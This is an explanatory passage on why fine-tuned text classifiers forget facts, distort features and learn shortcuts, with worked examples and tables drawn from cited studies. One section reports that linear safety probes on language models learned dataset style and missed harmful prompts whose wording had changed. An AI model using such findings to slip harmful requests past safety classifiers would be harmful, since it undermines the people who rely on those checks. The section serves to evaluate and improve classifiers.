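Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) found the same kind of loss in a much smaller model. It had 44 million parameters excluding its word-piece table, between the sizes of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models. They pretrained it on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it had stored about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing some of the original biographies into the fine-tuning data helped it recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

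A transformer's attention layers move information between words, and its feed-forward layers then process each word's vector separately. In this experiment, the attention layers' patterns changed very little while the model lost the facts. A toy network with no attention layers showed the same losses, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the feed-forward layers.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested this more directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) by training only some of the layers. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts kept out of training. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall when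 they left the unknown facts out of training. Two larger models showed the same pattern. The table gives the smallest model's final accuracy in percent.

| Layers trained | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with no unknown facts | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

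Training only the attention layers taught the model how to answer the questions but added almost none of the new facts, and the model kept nearly all of the old ones.

The model probably doesn't lose old facts because it runs out of room. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and trained the model on which country each was in. Some had realistic names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while training on a million with codes lowered it by no more than 4. A shortage of room should have caused similar losses in both cases.

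They attribute this to interference between similar names. The base model gives "Bergadena" and "Milan" similar vectors, so an update that ties Bergadena to Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. In their simplified mathematical account, the push is proportional to the dot product of the two vectors, which measures how much the vectors overlap. A further test with 10,000 places fits this explanation: as they made the names more like real ones in four stages, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

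Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the loss, while still teaching the new facts, with a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then continued on all the facts with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from the copy's. Held-out accuracy then fell by only about 2 points. Ordinary training data may do less harm than the training sets in these experiments, because half of each set is new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started.

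### What carries over to a classifier

All of these models wrote answers to questions, while a classifier only chooses a label, which carries much less information. One of the bank's three labels carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, and one of the 77 labels in BANKING77 carries at most 6.3 bits. A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies carries 16 bits.

Most labels also add little new information. The base model already represents "I lost my card" and "my card is missing" in similar ways, so once fine-tuning has connected one of them to *lost card*, connecting the other takes little further change. A classifier should therefore store far less than a model that learns thousands of unrelated facts, and so forget less. This is an inference from the question-answering results, which did not test classifiers.

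If staff mislabelled a hundred messages, those messages would resemble unknown facts, because the classifier could match their labels only by memorising each one. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that it would learn these labels late in training, so the bank could keep it from memorising most of them by ending training when accuracy on a separate set of messages stops rising.

Forgetting is also harder to notice in a classifier. A question-answering model that has forgotten that Milan is in Italy will give a wrong answer when someone asks where Milan is, but nobody asks the bank's classifier such questions. If fine-tuning has made the classifier worse at interpreting a slang word that appears in no labelled message, the bank will find out only when a customer uses the word, because test messages from the same source as the training messages probably won't contain it.

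### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also harm a classifier without teaching it any new facts. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which takes less compute because it freezes the base model and trains only the classification head. They explain the difference between the two methods using a network with two linear layers, one for the base and one for the head.

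A small version of their argument fits the bank. Let $x_1$ be the number of formal phrases in a message that report a missing card, such as "report the loss", and let $x_2$ be the number of casual ones, such as "card gone". Suppose that in pretraining the base model learned that both mean the same thing, and combined them into one feature:

$$h = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2, \qquad b_1 = 0.6,\; b_2 = 0.8$$

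The head multiplies this feature by a number $v$ to get the score for *lost card*. Suppose the right score is $2h$, which equals $1.2x_1 + 1.6x_2$. The bank's labelled messages are all formal, so $x_2 = 0$ in every one.

If the bank trains only the head, fitting the formal messages requires $0.6v = 1.2$, so $v$ becomes 2. The classifier then also gives casual messages the right score, although it was never trained on labelled casual messages.

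Full fine-tuning changes $b_1$ and $b_2$ too. For a message with error $e = vh - y$, where $y$ is the right score, one step of training at learning rate $\eta$ makes these changes:

$$\Delta v = -2\eta\, e\, h, \qquad \Delta b_1 = -2\eta\, e\, v\, x_1, \qquad \Delta b_2 = -2\eta\, e\, v\, x_2$$

The change to $b_2$ is always zero because $x_2$ is zero, so $b_2$ stays at 0.8. $v$ and $b_1$ grow together, since raising either one reduces the error. If $v$ starts at zero and the steps are very small, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow by equal amounts, and training ends with $v \approx 1.02$ and $b_1 \approx 1.18$. Their product is 1.2, so every formal message gets exactly the right score. But a casual phrase gets $1.02 \times 0.8 \approx 0.81$ when it should get 1.6.

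The head needed to reach 2 but stopped at about 1, because the feature for formal phrases had grown to make up the difference. The feature for casual phrases had not grown. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

In a real classifier, the head usually starts with random weights, so its first predictions are mostly wrong. The large errors send large gradients through these random weights into the base model, which changes a great deal before the head has learned anything useful. The base changes mainly in the directions that the training inputs cover, and the head learns to use the changed features. The features of an unfamiliar input change less, so the head no longer matches them.

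Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks with many features, assuming the unfamiliar inputs vary in directions the training data does not cover. As the pretrained features get closer to ideal, the linear probe's error on unfamiliar inputs becomes vanishingly small compared with that of full fine-tuning. This holds at every point during fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. On familiar inputs, full fine-tuning does better if the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can correct them and a linear probe cannot.

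Here and in the results on forgetting, an update mostly affects inputs that overlap with the training examples, but the harm falls on different inputs. In the forgetting results, facts about names similar to the new ones suffered most. Kaplan and colleagues' model could already answer the held-out questions, so changes near the new facts did harm. A new classifier's head is fitted to the changed features, so it loses accuracy on inputs whose features did not change with them.

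### The trade in practice

Kumar and colleagues tested real networks on ten pairs of image collections, with training sets of 20,000 to over a million pictures. In one pair, the classifier learned from sketches and then had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
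| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than the linear probe on familiar pictures and 7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. Sketches account for a good part of the gap on unfamiliar pictures. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on them, against 79.7% for the linear probe, and without them the average gap would be about 5 points. Even when training stopped at the best point for unfamiliar pictures, which a developer normally cannot know, full fine-tuning scored 61.3% against the linear probe's 67.1%.

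The direct evidence for feature distortion is less clear than these accuracies. In one collection of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the vectors of familiar pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar pictures by 0.0167. Familiar pictures moved more, as the theory predicts, but in the two-layer example the unfamiliar feature did not move at all. Some movement is expected because real pictures of unfamiliar animals share many features with the training pictures. Still, the difference is so small that it is hard to say how much of the lost accuracy comes from uneven movement.

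### Training the head first

A developer can avoid fine-tuning the base with a random head by first training the head on the frozen base, then fine-tuning everything. In the bank example, the first stage would bring $v$ to 2 and the error to zero, so the second stage would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this works covers only perfect pretrained features, as in the example. In practice, some error remains after the first stage, and fine-tuning corrects it with smaller changes to the base. On the animal pictures, the vectors moved less than a tenth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning, and OOD accuracy rose from 77.8% to 82.6%.

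The method did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all ten OOD tests and took about the same computing time. It did worse on one in-distribution test of satellite images, scoring 51.8% against full fine-tuning's 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features for these images may not have been good enough.

Fine-tuning could plausibly distort BERT's features too, but training the head first may not help much. BERT's summary vector is of little use before fine-tuning, so a head trained on it may not be a much better starting point than a random one. A developer who wants to try this method on text should test both it and ordinary fine-tuning on messages from a second source.

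A later image experiment shows that training the head first can also backfire when labels are few. In *SAFT*, Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture without labelled examples by comparing it with the written name of each class, so its accuracy before fine-tuning comes from pretraining alone. They then fine-tuned it on 16 labelled pictures per class from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and tested it on ImageNet and on four collections of different pictures with the same labels.

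| Method | ImageNet (%) | Four other collections, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.6 | 56.2 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 71.7 | 54.1 |
| LoRA | 72.7 | 60.5 |
| SAFT | 72.7 | 61.3 |

Most of the accuracy came from pretraining. Full fine-tuning added about 5 points on familiar pictures and lost 1 on the others, while training a head first lost 3. The number of trained parameters suggests that full fine-tuning kept CLIP's text encoder as its head, which already matched the pictures well, while the head-first method had to learn a new head from 16 pictures per class. This may explain its larger loss. If so, the result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' theory that training a head first helps only if it produces a better head than fine-tuning would otherwise start with.

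### Changing fewer parameters

The methods in the last two rows of the table limit how much of the base model can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix it adapts and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts it trains. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 addition has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. SAFT, a sparse method, calculates the average gradient of the loss for every parameter, trains the parameters with the largest averages, and freezes the rest. In the CLIP experiment, it trained about 0.1% of the parameters.

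Both methods did better than full fine-tuning on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Choosing the same number of parameters at random gave an average of 58.4% on the four other collections, still higher than the 56.2% from full fine-tuning. A good part of SAFT's advantage therefore comes from training few parameters. But the random choice reached only 68.8% on ImageNet, so it matters which parameters a developer trains.

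Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison on text with a 738-million-parameter version of T5. For each task, they trained it on one dataset and tested it on three others. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then average OOD accuracy, in percent.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Full | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 85.8 / 37.9 | 91.2 / 56.2 | 90.4 / 57.7 | 89.6 / 58.3 |
| Toxicity | 14.9 / 54.3 | 85.4 / 65.2 | 86.2 / 64.8 | 85.3 / 66.7 |
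| Whether one sentence follows from another | 35.0 / 32.7 | 89.3 / 46.2 | 89.2 / 46.8 | 86.7 / 48.2 |

Here full fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy 11 to 18 points above that of the untuned model. T5 clearly learned something from one source's labelled text that helped on other sources, although part of the gain may come only from learning which words to give as labels.

SAFT's OOD accuracy is about 1 to 2 points higher than full fine-tuning's on average, but the gain is inconsistent. In sentiment analysis, SAFT did better on all three unfamiliar datasets. In each of the other two tasks, it did better on only one, by a margin large enough to raise the average. Nguyen and colleagues also appear to have chosen LoRA's rank and SAFT's sparsity using OOD results, which favours these methods because full fine-tuning has no equivalent setting to choose. Every method's OOD accuracy remained about 19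 to 43 points below its in-distribution accuracy, so changing fewer parameters removed only a small part of the loss.

Training fewer parameters does not reliably prevent forgetting either. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks on their mixture of known and unknown facts, and final accuracy on the held-out facts was still close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning remains a good choice when the classifier will mostly see inputs like its training data. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, it beat the linear probe on both OOD datasets that closely replicated the training images, in one case by 92.3% to 82.7%. In an earlier image study that Kumar and colleagues cite (Kornblith and colleagues, 2019), linear probes could do better with very few labeled examples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 per class.

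Full fine-tuning can also do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar inputs if the base model is poor. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one pretrained image model with an older, weaker version, full fine-tuning did better even on out-of-distribution inputs. It would probably also work better for a bank adapting the original English BERT to messages in Wolof, because freezing most of the model would preserve features that are of little use for Wolof.

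## Why does a classifier that passes its tests fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Many different rules can fit the same labelled examples. If these rules give the same answers on a test set from the same source, the test cannot distinguish them, but they may still give different answers on inputs from elsewhere. Some of them depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass every test its developer runs and then fail when the feature stops predicting the label.

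### A shortcut that beats the real cue

Suppose a company has 2,000 labelled emails, half of them phishing, and uses them to train a classifier to recognise phishing. Most of the legitimate emails come from its own staff and end with the company's standard footer. The rule "no footer means phishing" is therefore right for 95% of the emails. A rule based on a real sign of phishing, a link whose address doesn't match the claimed sender, is right for 85%.

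The company then uses the classifier on mail from outside. Customers don't use the footer, and some attackers copy it, so the footer now indicates the correct label only half the time. The link still indicates the correct label for 85% of the mail. If the two cues' errors are independent, the counts are as follows.

| | 2,000 training emails | 2,000 emails in use |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 1,615 | 850 |
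| Only the footer right | 285 | 150 |
| Only the link right | 85 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 150 |

A classifier that follows the footer scores 95% in training and 50% in use, while one that follows the link scores 85% both times. On the training emails, using both cues is no more accurate than using the footer alone. The cues disagree on 370 of these emails, and the footer is right on 285 of those, so the most accurate rule always follows the footer. Adding the link changes only the stated probability, which by Bayes' rule is 99% when the cues agree and 77% when they disagree. In use, a classifier that uses both cues this way is right on 85% of the emails where they agree and 15% of those where they disagree.

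More emails from the same source would not help, because the classifier would still rely on the footer. A developer who compared the two classifiers by test score would choose the worse one, because it scores ten points higher.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because the rule that scores best on the training distribution has to use the shortcut. In one of their examples, an image classifier for skin lesions relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. They distinguish structural failure from underspecification, in which many rules score equally well and training returns one more or less arbitrarily. The company would have an underspecification problem if the footer and the link each gave the right label for 95% of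 its emails.

### Easy features have an advantage

When several rules fit about equally well, training tends to produce the easiest to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this with artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They gave small networks 3,200 training examples, each a list of 100 numbers that mixed two features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. When they made the shortcut's signal 64 times as strong as the core feature's, the networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would.

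Linear models showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. A standard image network showed a similar bias on pictures of a circle and a square, relying too heavily on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

How easy a text feature is to learn depends partly on the base model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model is predicted by how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and by how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that early in training, models learned a shortcut based on matching words faster than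 one based on associations between particular words and answers. A likely reason is that a transformer's attention layers can already match words, whereas the model needs hundreds of training steps to learn a statistical association between a word and an answer.

### Word overlap in HANS

The classic demonstration in text comes from natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied classifiers trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 such pairs. They suspected that a classifier could do well by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" does imply "The actor paid the judge".

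In the MNLI training data, 2,158 pairs support this word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. Those 261 are weak evidence against the rule because in 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A classifier could handle those 133 by keeping the overlap rule and adding a second crude rule about words like "not".

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs, to find out what the classifiers had learned. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs. A fine-tuned BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI and was almost always right on HANS when the rule was right. When the rule was wrong, BERT mostly scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

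The sentences are not especially hard for people. Paid online workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves of the test, which suggests they were not using the overlap rule.

BERT probably had the grammar it needed. In an earlier study, the same base model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with 30,000 extra HANS-like pairs (about 8% of the size of MNLI), it did very well on HANS and scored 84.4% on MNLI.

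This repair did not extend to every new sentence type. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra pairs. BERT handled some of the missing types well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis. The extra pairs still included many passives that don't, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to treat every passive premise as not implying the hypothesis.

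### One hundred runs of the same classifier

The 0% on swapped sentences came from one fine-tuned BERT, and repeating the training could have given a very different figure. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same base model on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the four HANS rows cover only cases where the overlap rule is wrong.

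| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS, premise with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| HANS, two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| HANS, passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI pairs. From those results alone, the 100 classifiers would have seemed nearly interchangeable.

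*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how later researchers divided the runs into two groups. One group used grammar with some success, and the other treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space, so a run cannot move from one region to the other through small changes without its training loss first rising. Chance events early in fine-tuning may determine which region a run ends up in.

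D'Amour and colleagues use disagreement between training runs to tell underspecification from structural failure. Every run should show the same defect if the training data favours a shortcut, but runs will differ if the data doesn't favour one solution over another. By this standard, the results on HANS show both problems. Accuracy on swapped sentences varied widely between runs, while no run scored above 4% on passives.

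A developer who chooses a model by its test score can miss large differences between models. All 100 runs scored within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI, so their scores give little basis for distinguishing a run that fails on every swapped sentence from one that gets two-thirds of them right.

Small differences in score may not predict accuracy even on more data from the same source. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning the smaller BERT 1,000 times on another sentence-pair task. The 15% of runs that scored highest on the validation set, which developers use to choose between models, were only 0.09% better than average on the test set. Validation scores predicted test scores better for the larger BERT, whose runs varied much more.

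A developer could keep several training runs with similar scores and compare them on a few hundred inputs where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. If some runs do well, the developer can pick one and check it on fresh inputs of the same kind. If every run fails, choosing between them won't help, and the developer has to change the training data.

### When topic gives the label away

A classifier can learn topic as a shortcut even when its labels have nothing to do with topic. Genre labels are an example, since a news report and an editorial can cover the same subject. *Stable Classification of Text Genres* (Petrenz and Webber, 2011) studied this with *New York Times* articles, years before BERT. In the training set, every news report was about education, every editorial about defence and every letter to the editor about medicine. One test set had the same pairings, and another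 had only the other six combinations of genre and topic.

A classifier that used the words in each article was among the best on the first test set, but on the second it scored below 33.3%, the score expected from guessing among three genres. In another experiment, a classifier using 13 simple measurements, such as average sentence length, scored 72.9% on the familiar pairings and 70.8% on the new ones. Adding the frequencies of 36 parts of speech raised the first score to 87.1% but the second only to 72.5%, so testing on familiar pairings alone would have greatly overstated the improvement.

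Some of the added features were useful on both test sets. In these articles, the frequency of past-tense verbs varied more by genre than by topic, while the frequency of plural nouns varied more by topic. Removing all 36 features would therefore discard real cues along with the shortcuts. Petrenz and Webber acknowledge that a complete change of pairings is an extreme case.

The examples in a prompt can mislead large language models in a similar way. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, showed GPT-4o five examples and asked it to tell two genres apart. It scored 90.4% when the examples shared the test texts' topic and 68.8% when they didn't. Telling it to ignore topic and listing stylistic features to use raised the lower score to 76.0%. On a second task, recognising machine-written text,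 similar instructions raised the score with off-topic examples from 65.2% to 85.2%, slightly above the 82.8% it reached with on-topic ones.

Each genre score is based on only 250 test texts, and Roussinov and colleagues did not fine-tune any models. Still, the results suggest that a few examples can lead a model to the wrong rule even when it can follow a better one. Instructions can correct this in a prompted model, but an ordinary fine-tuned classifier does not take instructions.

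### Probes that learned the style of a dataset

Safety classifiers are vulnerable to this problem when developers take harmful and harmless prompts from separate datasets. Any difference between the datasets, such as how requests are phrased, then predicts the label. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with linear probes on seven frozen language models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one dataset of harmless instructions and one of two datasets of harmful prompts.

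| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy across the probes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training datasets | Both | 98.8–100 |
| Dolly, an unfamiliar dataset | Harmless | 79.2–95.2 |
| HarmBench, an unfamiliar dataset | Harmful | 0–30.5 |
| AdvBench, an unfamiliar dataset | Harmful | 0.4–43.4 |

The fall from about 99% to below 50% should be interpreted carefully, because each unfamiliar dataset has only one correct label. A probe that labeled everything harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two, and these probes strongly tended to label prompts harmless. But a badly placed threshold cannot explain every result, because one probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts.

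Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also relied on alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" as harmful.

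Some of the edited prompts may have been strange because the instructions asked for replacements that sounded like the original words. That could explain some of the errors, but not why the probes failed on HarmBench and AdvBench, which nobody had edited.

The probes failed to use knowledge that the language models had. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly to label the prompts, the models correctly labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones.

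This study tested probes, so its figures do not apply directly to fully fine-tuned classifiers. Probes did better than fully fine-tuned models on unfamiliar pictures in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but freezing the model evidently does little to prevent failures when the labelled data contains a strong shortcut.

### Phishing emails and unclear labels

A recent phishing study is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, although its models are larger than most of the classifiers discussed here. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) used a form of LoRA to train two versions each of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They trained one version only on Enron emails, which are business messages and spam from the early 2000s. They trained the other on these emails plus SpamAssassin, an older and more varied public collection, and a set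 of phishing emails from around 2020. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Trained and tested on Enron | Trained and tested on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Bobe and colleagues interpret Llama's drop as a failure to generalise. But the two scores come from different training sets and different test sets, so they don't show what happens when a trained classifier is given unfamiliar emails. Llama may simply have learned the combined task poorly. Gemma's 0.60 is also puzzling, because this version was tested on the same kind of email it was trained on.

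The cues behind individual decisions were examined only for the Gemma version trained on all three collections. The analysis used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word moved the output, averaged over many combinations of the other words. Gemma appeared to treat a professional style as a sign of legitimacy. In one newsletter labelled as spam, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the output towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". This shortcut is plausible because about 60% of the emails came from the Enron collection. However, the evidence is a few hand-picked examples, none of which involve Llama or Mistral.

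The labels are also doubtful. Gemma's confident predictions contradicted 17% of the Enron labels and 22% of those in the newest collection. Most of these cases haven't been checked, and Gemma could be wrong about many of them, but a manual review found obvious scams labelled as legitimate. The collections also have different purposes. An unsolicited newsletter may be spam without being phishing, so Gemma's apparent mistake may partly be due to the collections using the same label differently.

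### Three causes of the same error

Suppose the company's filter lets through an email that asks for the reader's "seed phrase", the list of words that unlocks a cryptocurrency wallet. Staff say it should have been flagged. The error could have any of three causes:

- **A missing fact.** The base model never learned what a seed phrase is.
- **A shortcut.** The email has the company's footer, and the filter treats the footer as a sign of legitimacy.
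- **A changed label.** When staff labelled the training emails, the company counted only requests for its own passwords as phishing. It has since widened the definition.

The wrong label looks the same in all three cases, and the stated probability may be equally high. In the 100-run study, every run got the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI test pairs wrong, and McCoy and colleagues' examples suggest that these errors have several causes. One pair requires knowing roughly how long a forearm is. Another has nearly the same words in both sentences but swaps the names of two horses, so the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. A third has a questionable label, because the hypothesis mentions a report that is not in the premise. This is a labelling error, not a changed definition, but both make a reasonable answer count as wrong.

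A developer can tell the causes apart by editing the email, questioning the base model and asking staff to relabel some emails. None of the studies above ran all three tests on one classifier, so the expected results below are inferences from how each cause works.

| Test | Missing fact | Shortcut | Changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the footer and change nothing else | Still passes | Now flagged | Still passes |
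| Ask the base model what a seed phrase is | Wrong or inconsistent answers | Right answer | Right answer |
| Have staff relabel old training emails | Mostly the old labels | Mostly the old labels | Many new labels |

**Edited pairs** show whether a feature affects the label. The developer can also leave the footer in and replace "seed phrase" with "password". If the filter flags the new version, it can recognise a request for secret information, and the unfamiliar term is a likely cause of the error. Any edit can change the label, so the developer should also try removing another sentence of similar length for comparison.

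Removing the suspected shortcut from many emails gives a flip rate, the share of examples whose label changes. In *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of who is susceptible to misinformation, flip rates were mostly close to zero. The clearest exception was a fully fine-tuned Qwen model, which changed about 11% of its labels on one dataset, while the version in which only the head was trained changed none. A feature that looks like a shortcut may therefore have little effect on the classifier.

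If the base model generates text, a developer can simply ask it questions. With an encoder such as BERT, the developer can hide a word in "A seed phrase unlocks a cryptocurrency wallet" and check whether the model gives "wallet" a high probability. Trying several wordings is better than trying one, since Gekhman and colleagues' model could answer some questions only when certain sets of examples came before them. A correct answer from the base model doesn't prove that the fine-tuned classifier can still use the fact. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that training suppresses features a network doesn't use for its labels, though many remain partly recoverable.

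**Relabeling old emails** is the most direct way to check whether the definition has changed. Staff can relabel 50 or 100 old training emails by the current rules without seeing the old labels. If two people do this separately, their disagreements show how much variation is normal. If their labels differ from the old ones much more often than from each other, either the definition has changed or the old labels were wrong from the start.

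The developer can also train the filter further on a few dozen newly labelled emails and test it on others. If the cause is a shortcut, training on legitimate emails without the footer and phishing emails with it should improve results on other emails that break the pattern. If the cause is a missing fact, training on examples about seed phrases will probably help only with seed phrases, not with other unfamiliar terms. If results don't improve, the developer learns little, because a few dozen examples may be too few. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs to repair BERT's performance on HANS and did not determine how many were needed.

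An error can have more than one cause. If the filter depends on the footer and also has not learned what "seed phrase" means, removing the footer may leave the label unchanged, because the remaining text contains nothing the filter recognises as suspicious. The developer should therefore repeat the footer test on emails with a familiar request, such as one for a password, before ruling out the shortcut.

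## Does a better base model prevent the failure?

A better base model helps a classifier handle inputs unlike any of its labelled examples, but does little to stop it from relying on a shortcut that those examples reward. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) reached this conclusion from experiments on images in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. The evidence on text is less clear, though a 2026 comparison of emotion classifiers fits the same pattern. In that comparison, some large models with no training on the task also did much better on average than small classifiers trained on a different dataset.

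### Two ways to fail on new data

Suppose an image classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If most of the cats it later sees are outdoors, it will probably make many mistakes, even though its training set contained some outdoor cats. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this an in-support shift, because every new picture could have come from the training source. If the training photographs were all taken during the day and the later ones at night, the shift is out-of-support, and the classifier has to extrapolate.

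Both count as OOD, and the phishing filter from the previous section could face either. When attackers copy the company's footer, the shift is in-support, because a few training emails already combined phishing with the footer. If attackers instead imitate a familiar web address with lookalike letters from another alphabet, and no training email did this, the shift is out-of-support.

### What the starting weights can change

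Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with logistic regression, which scores an input $x$ by a weighted sum $w^\top x$. With labels $y = 1$ for phishing and $y = -1$ for legitimate, training minimises

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right).$$

Each step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y}{1 + e^{y\,w^\top x}}\; x.$$

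Every term in this sum is a multiple of some training input, so the weights can move only in directions that the training inputs cover. Call this set of directions $W$. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first part, $w^*$, depends only on the training data. Pretraining can affect only the second part, which is the component of the starting weights outside the covered directions.

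The phishing filter gives a worked example. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the footer is missing and −1 if it is present. Let $x_2$ be 1 if the link's address doesn't match the sender and −1 if it does. Let $x_3$ be 1 if the address contains lookalike letters and 0 otherwise. In the training emails the footer indicates the right label 95% of the time and the link 85%. If their errors are independent and equally common for both labels, the minimum is at

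$$w_1 = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad w_2 = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73,$$

whatever the starting weights. Because $x_3$ is 0 in every training email, $w_3$ never changes.

Suppose pretraining has set $w_3$ to 3, while a filter trained from scratch starts with $w_3$ at 0. An attacker sends an email with a copied footer, a mismatched link and lookalike letters. The first two cues add up to −1.21, so the filter trained from scratch gives phishing a probability of 23%. The pretrained filter adds 3 for the lookalike letters and gives 86%. But if the attacker leaves out the lookalike letters, both filters give 23%, because pretraining doesn't change the footer's weight.

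In a real classifier, unlike in this model, pretraining determines which features the network can easily extract, and fine-tuning may distort those features for unfamiliar inputs. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the pattern in real networks but does not prove that it occurs in them.

### The same pattern in image classifiers

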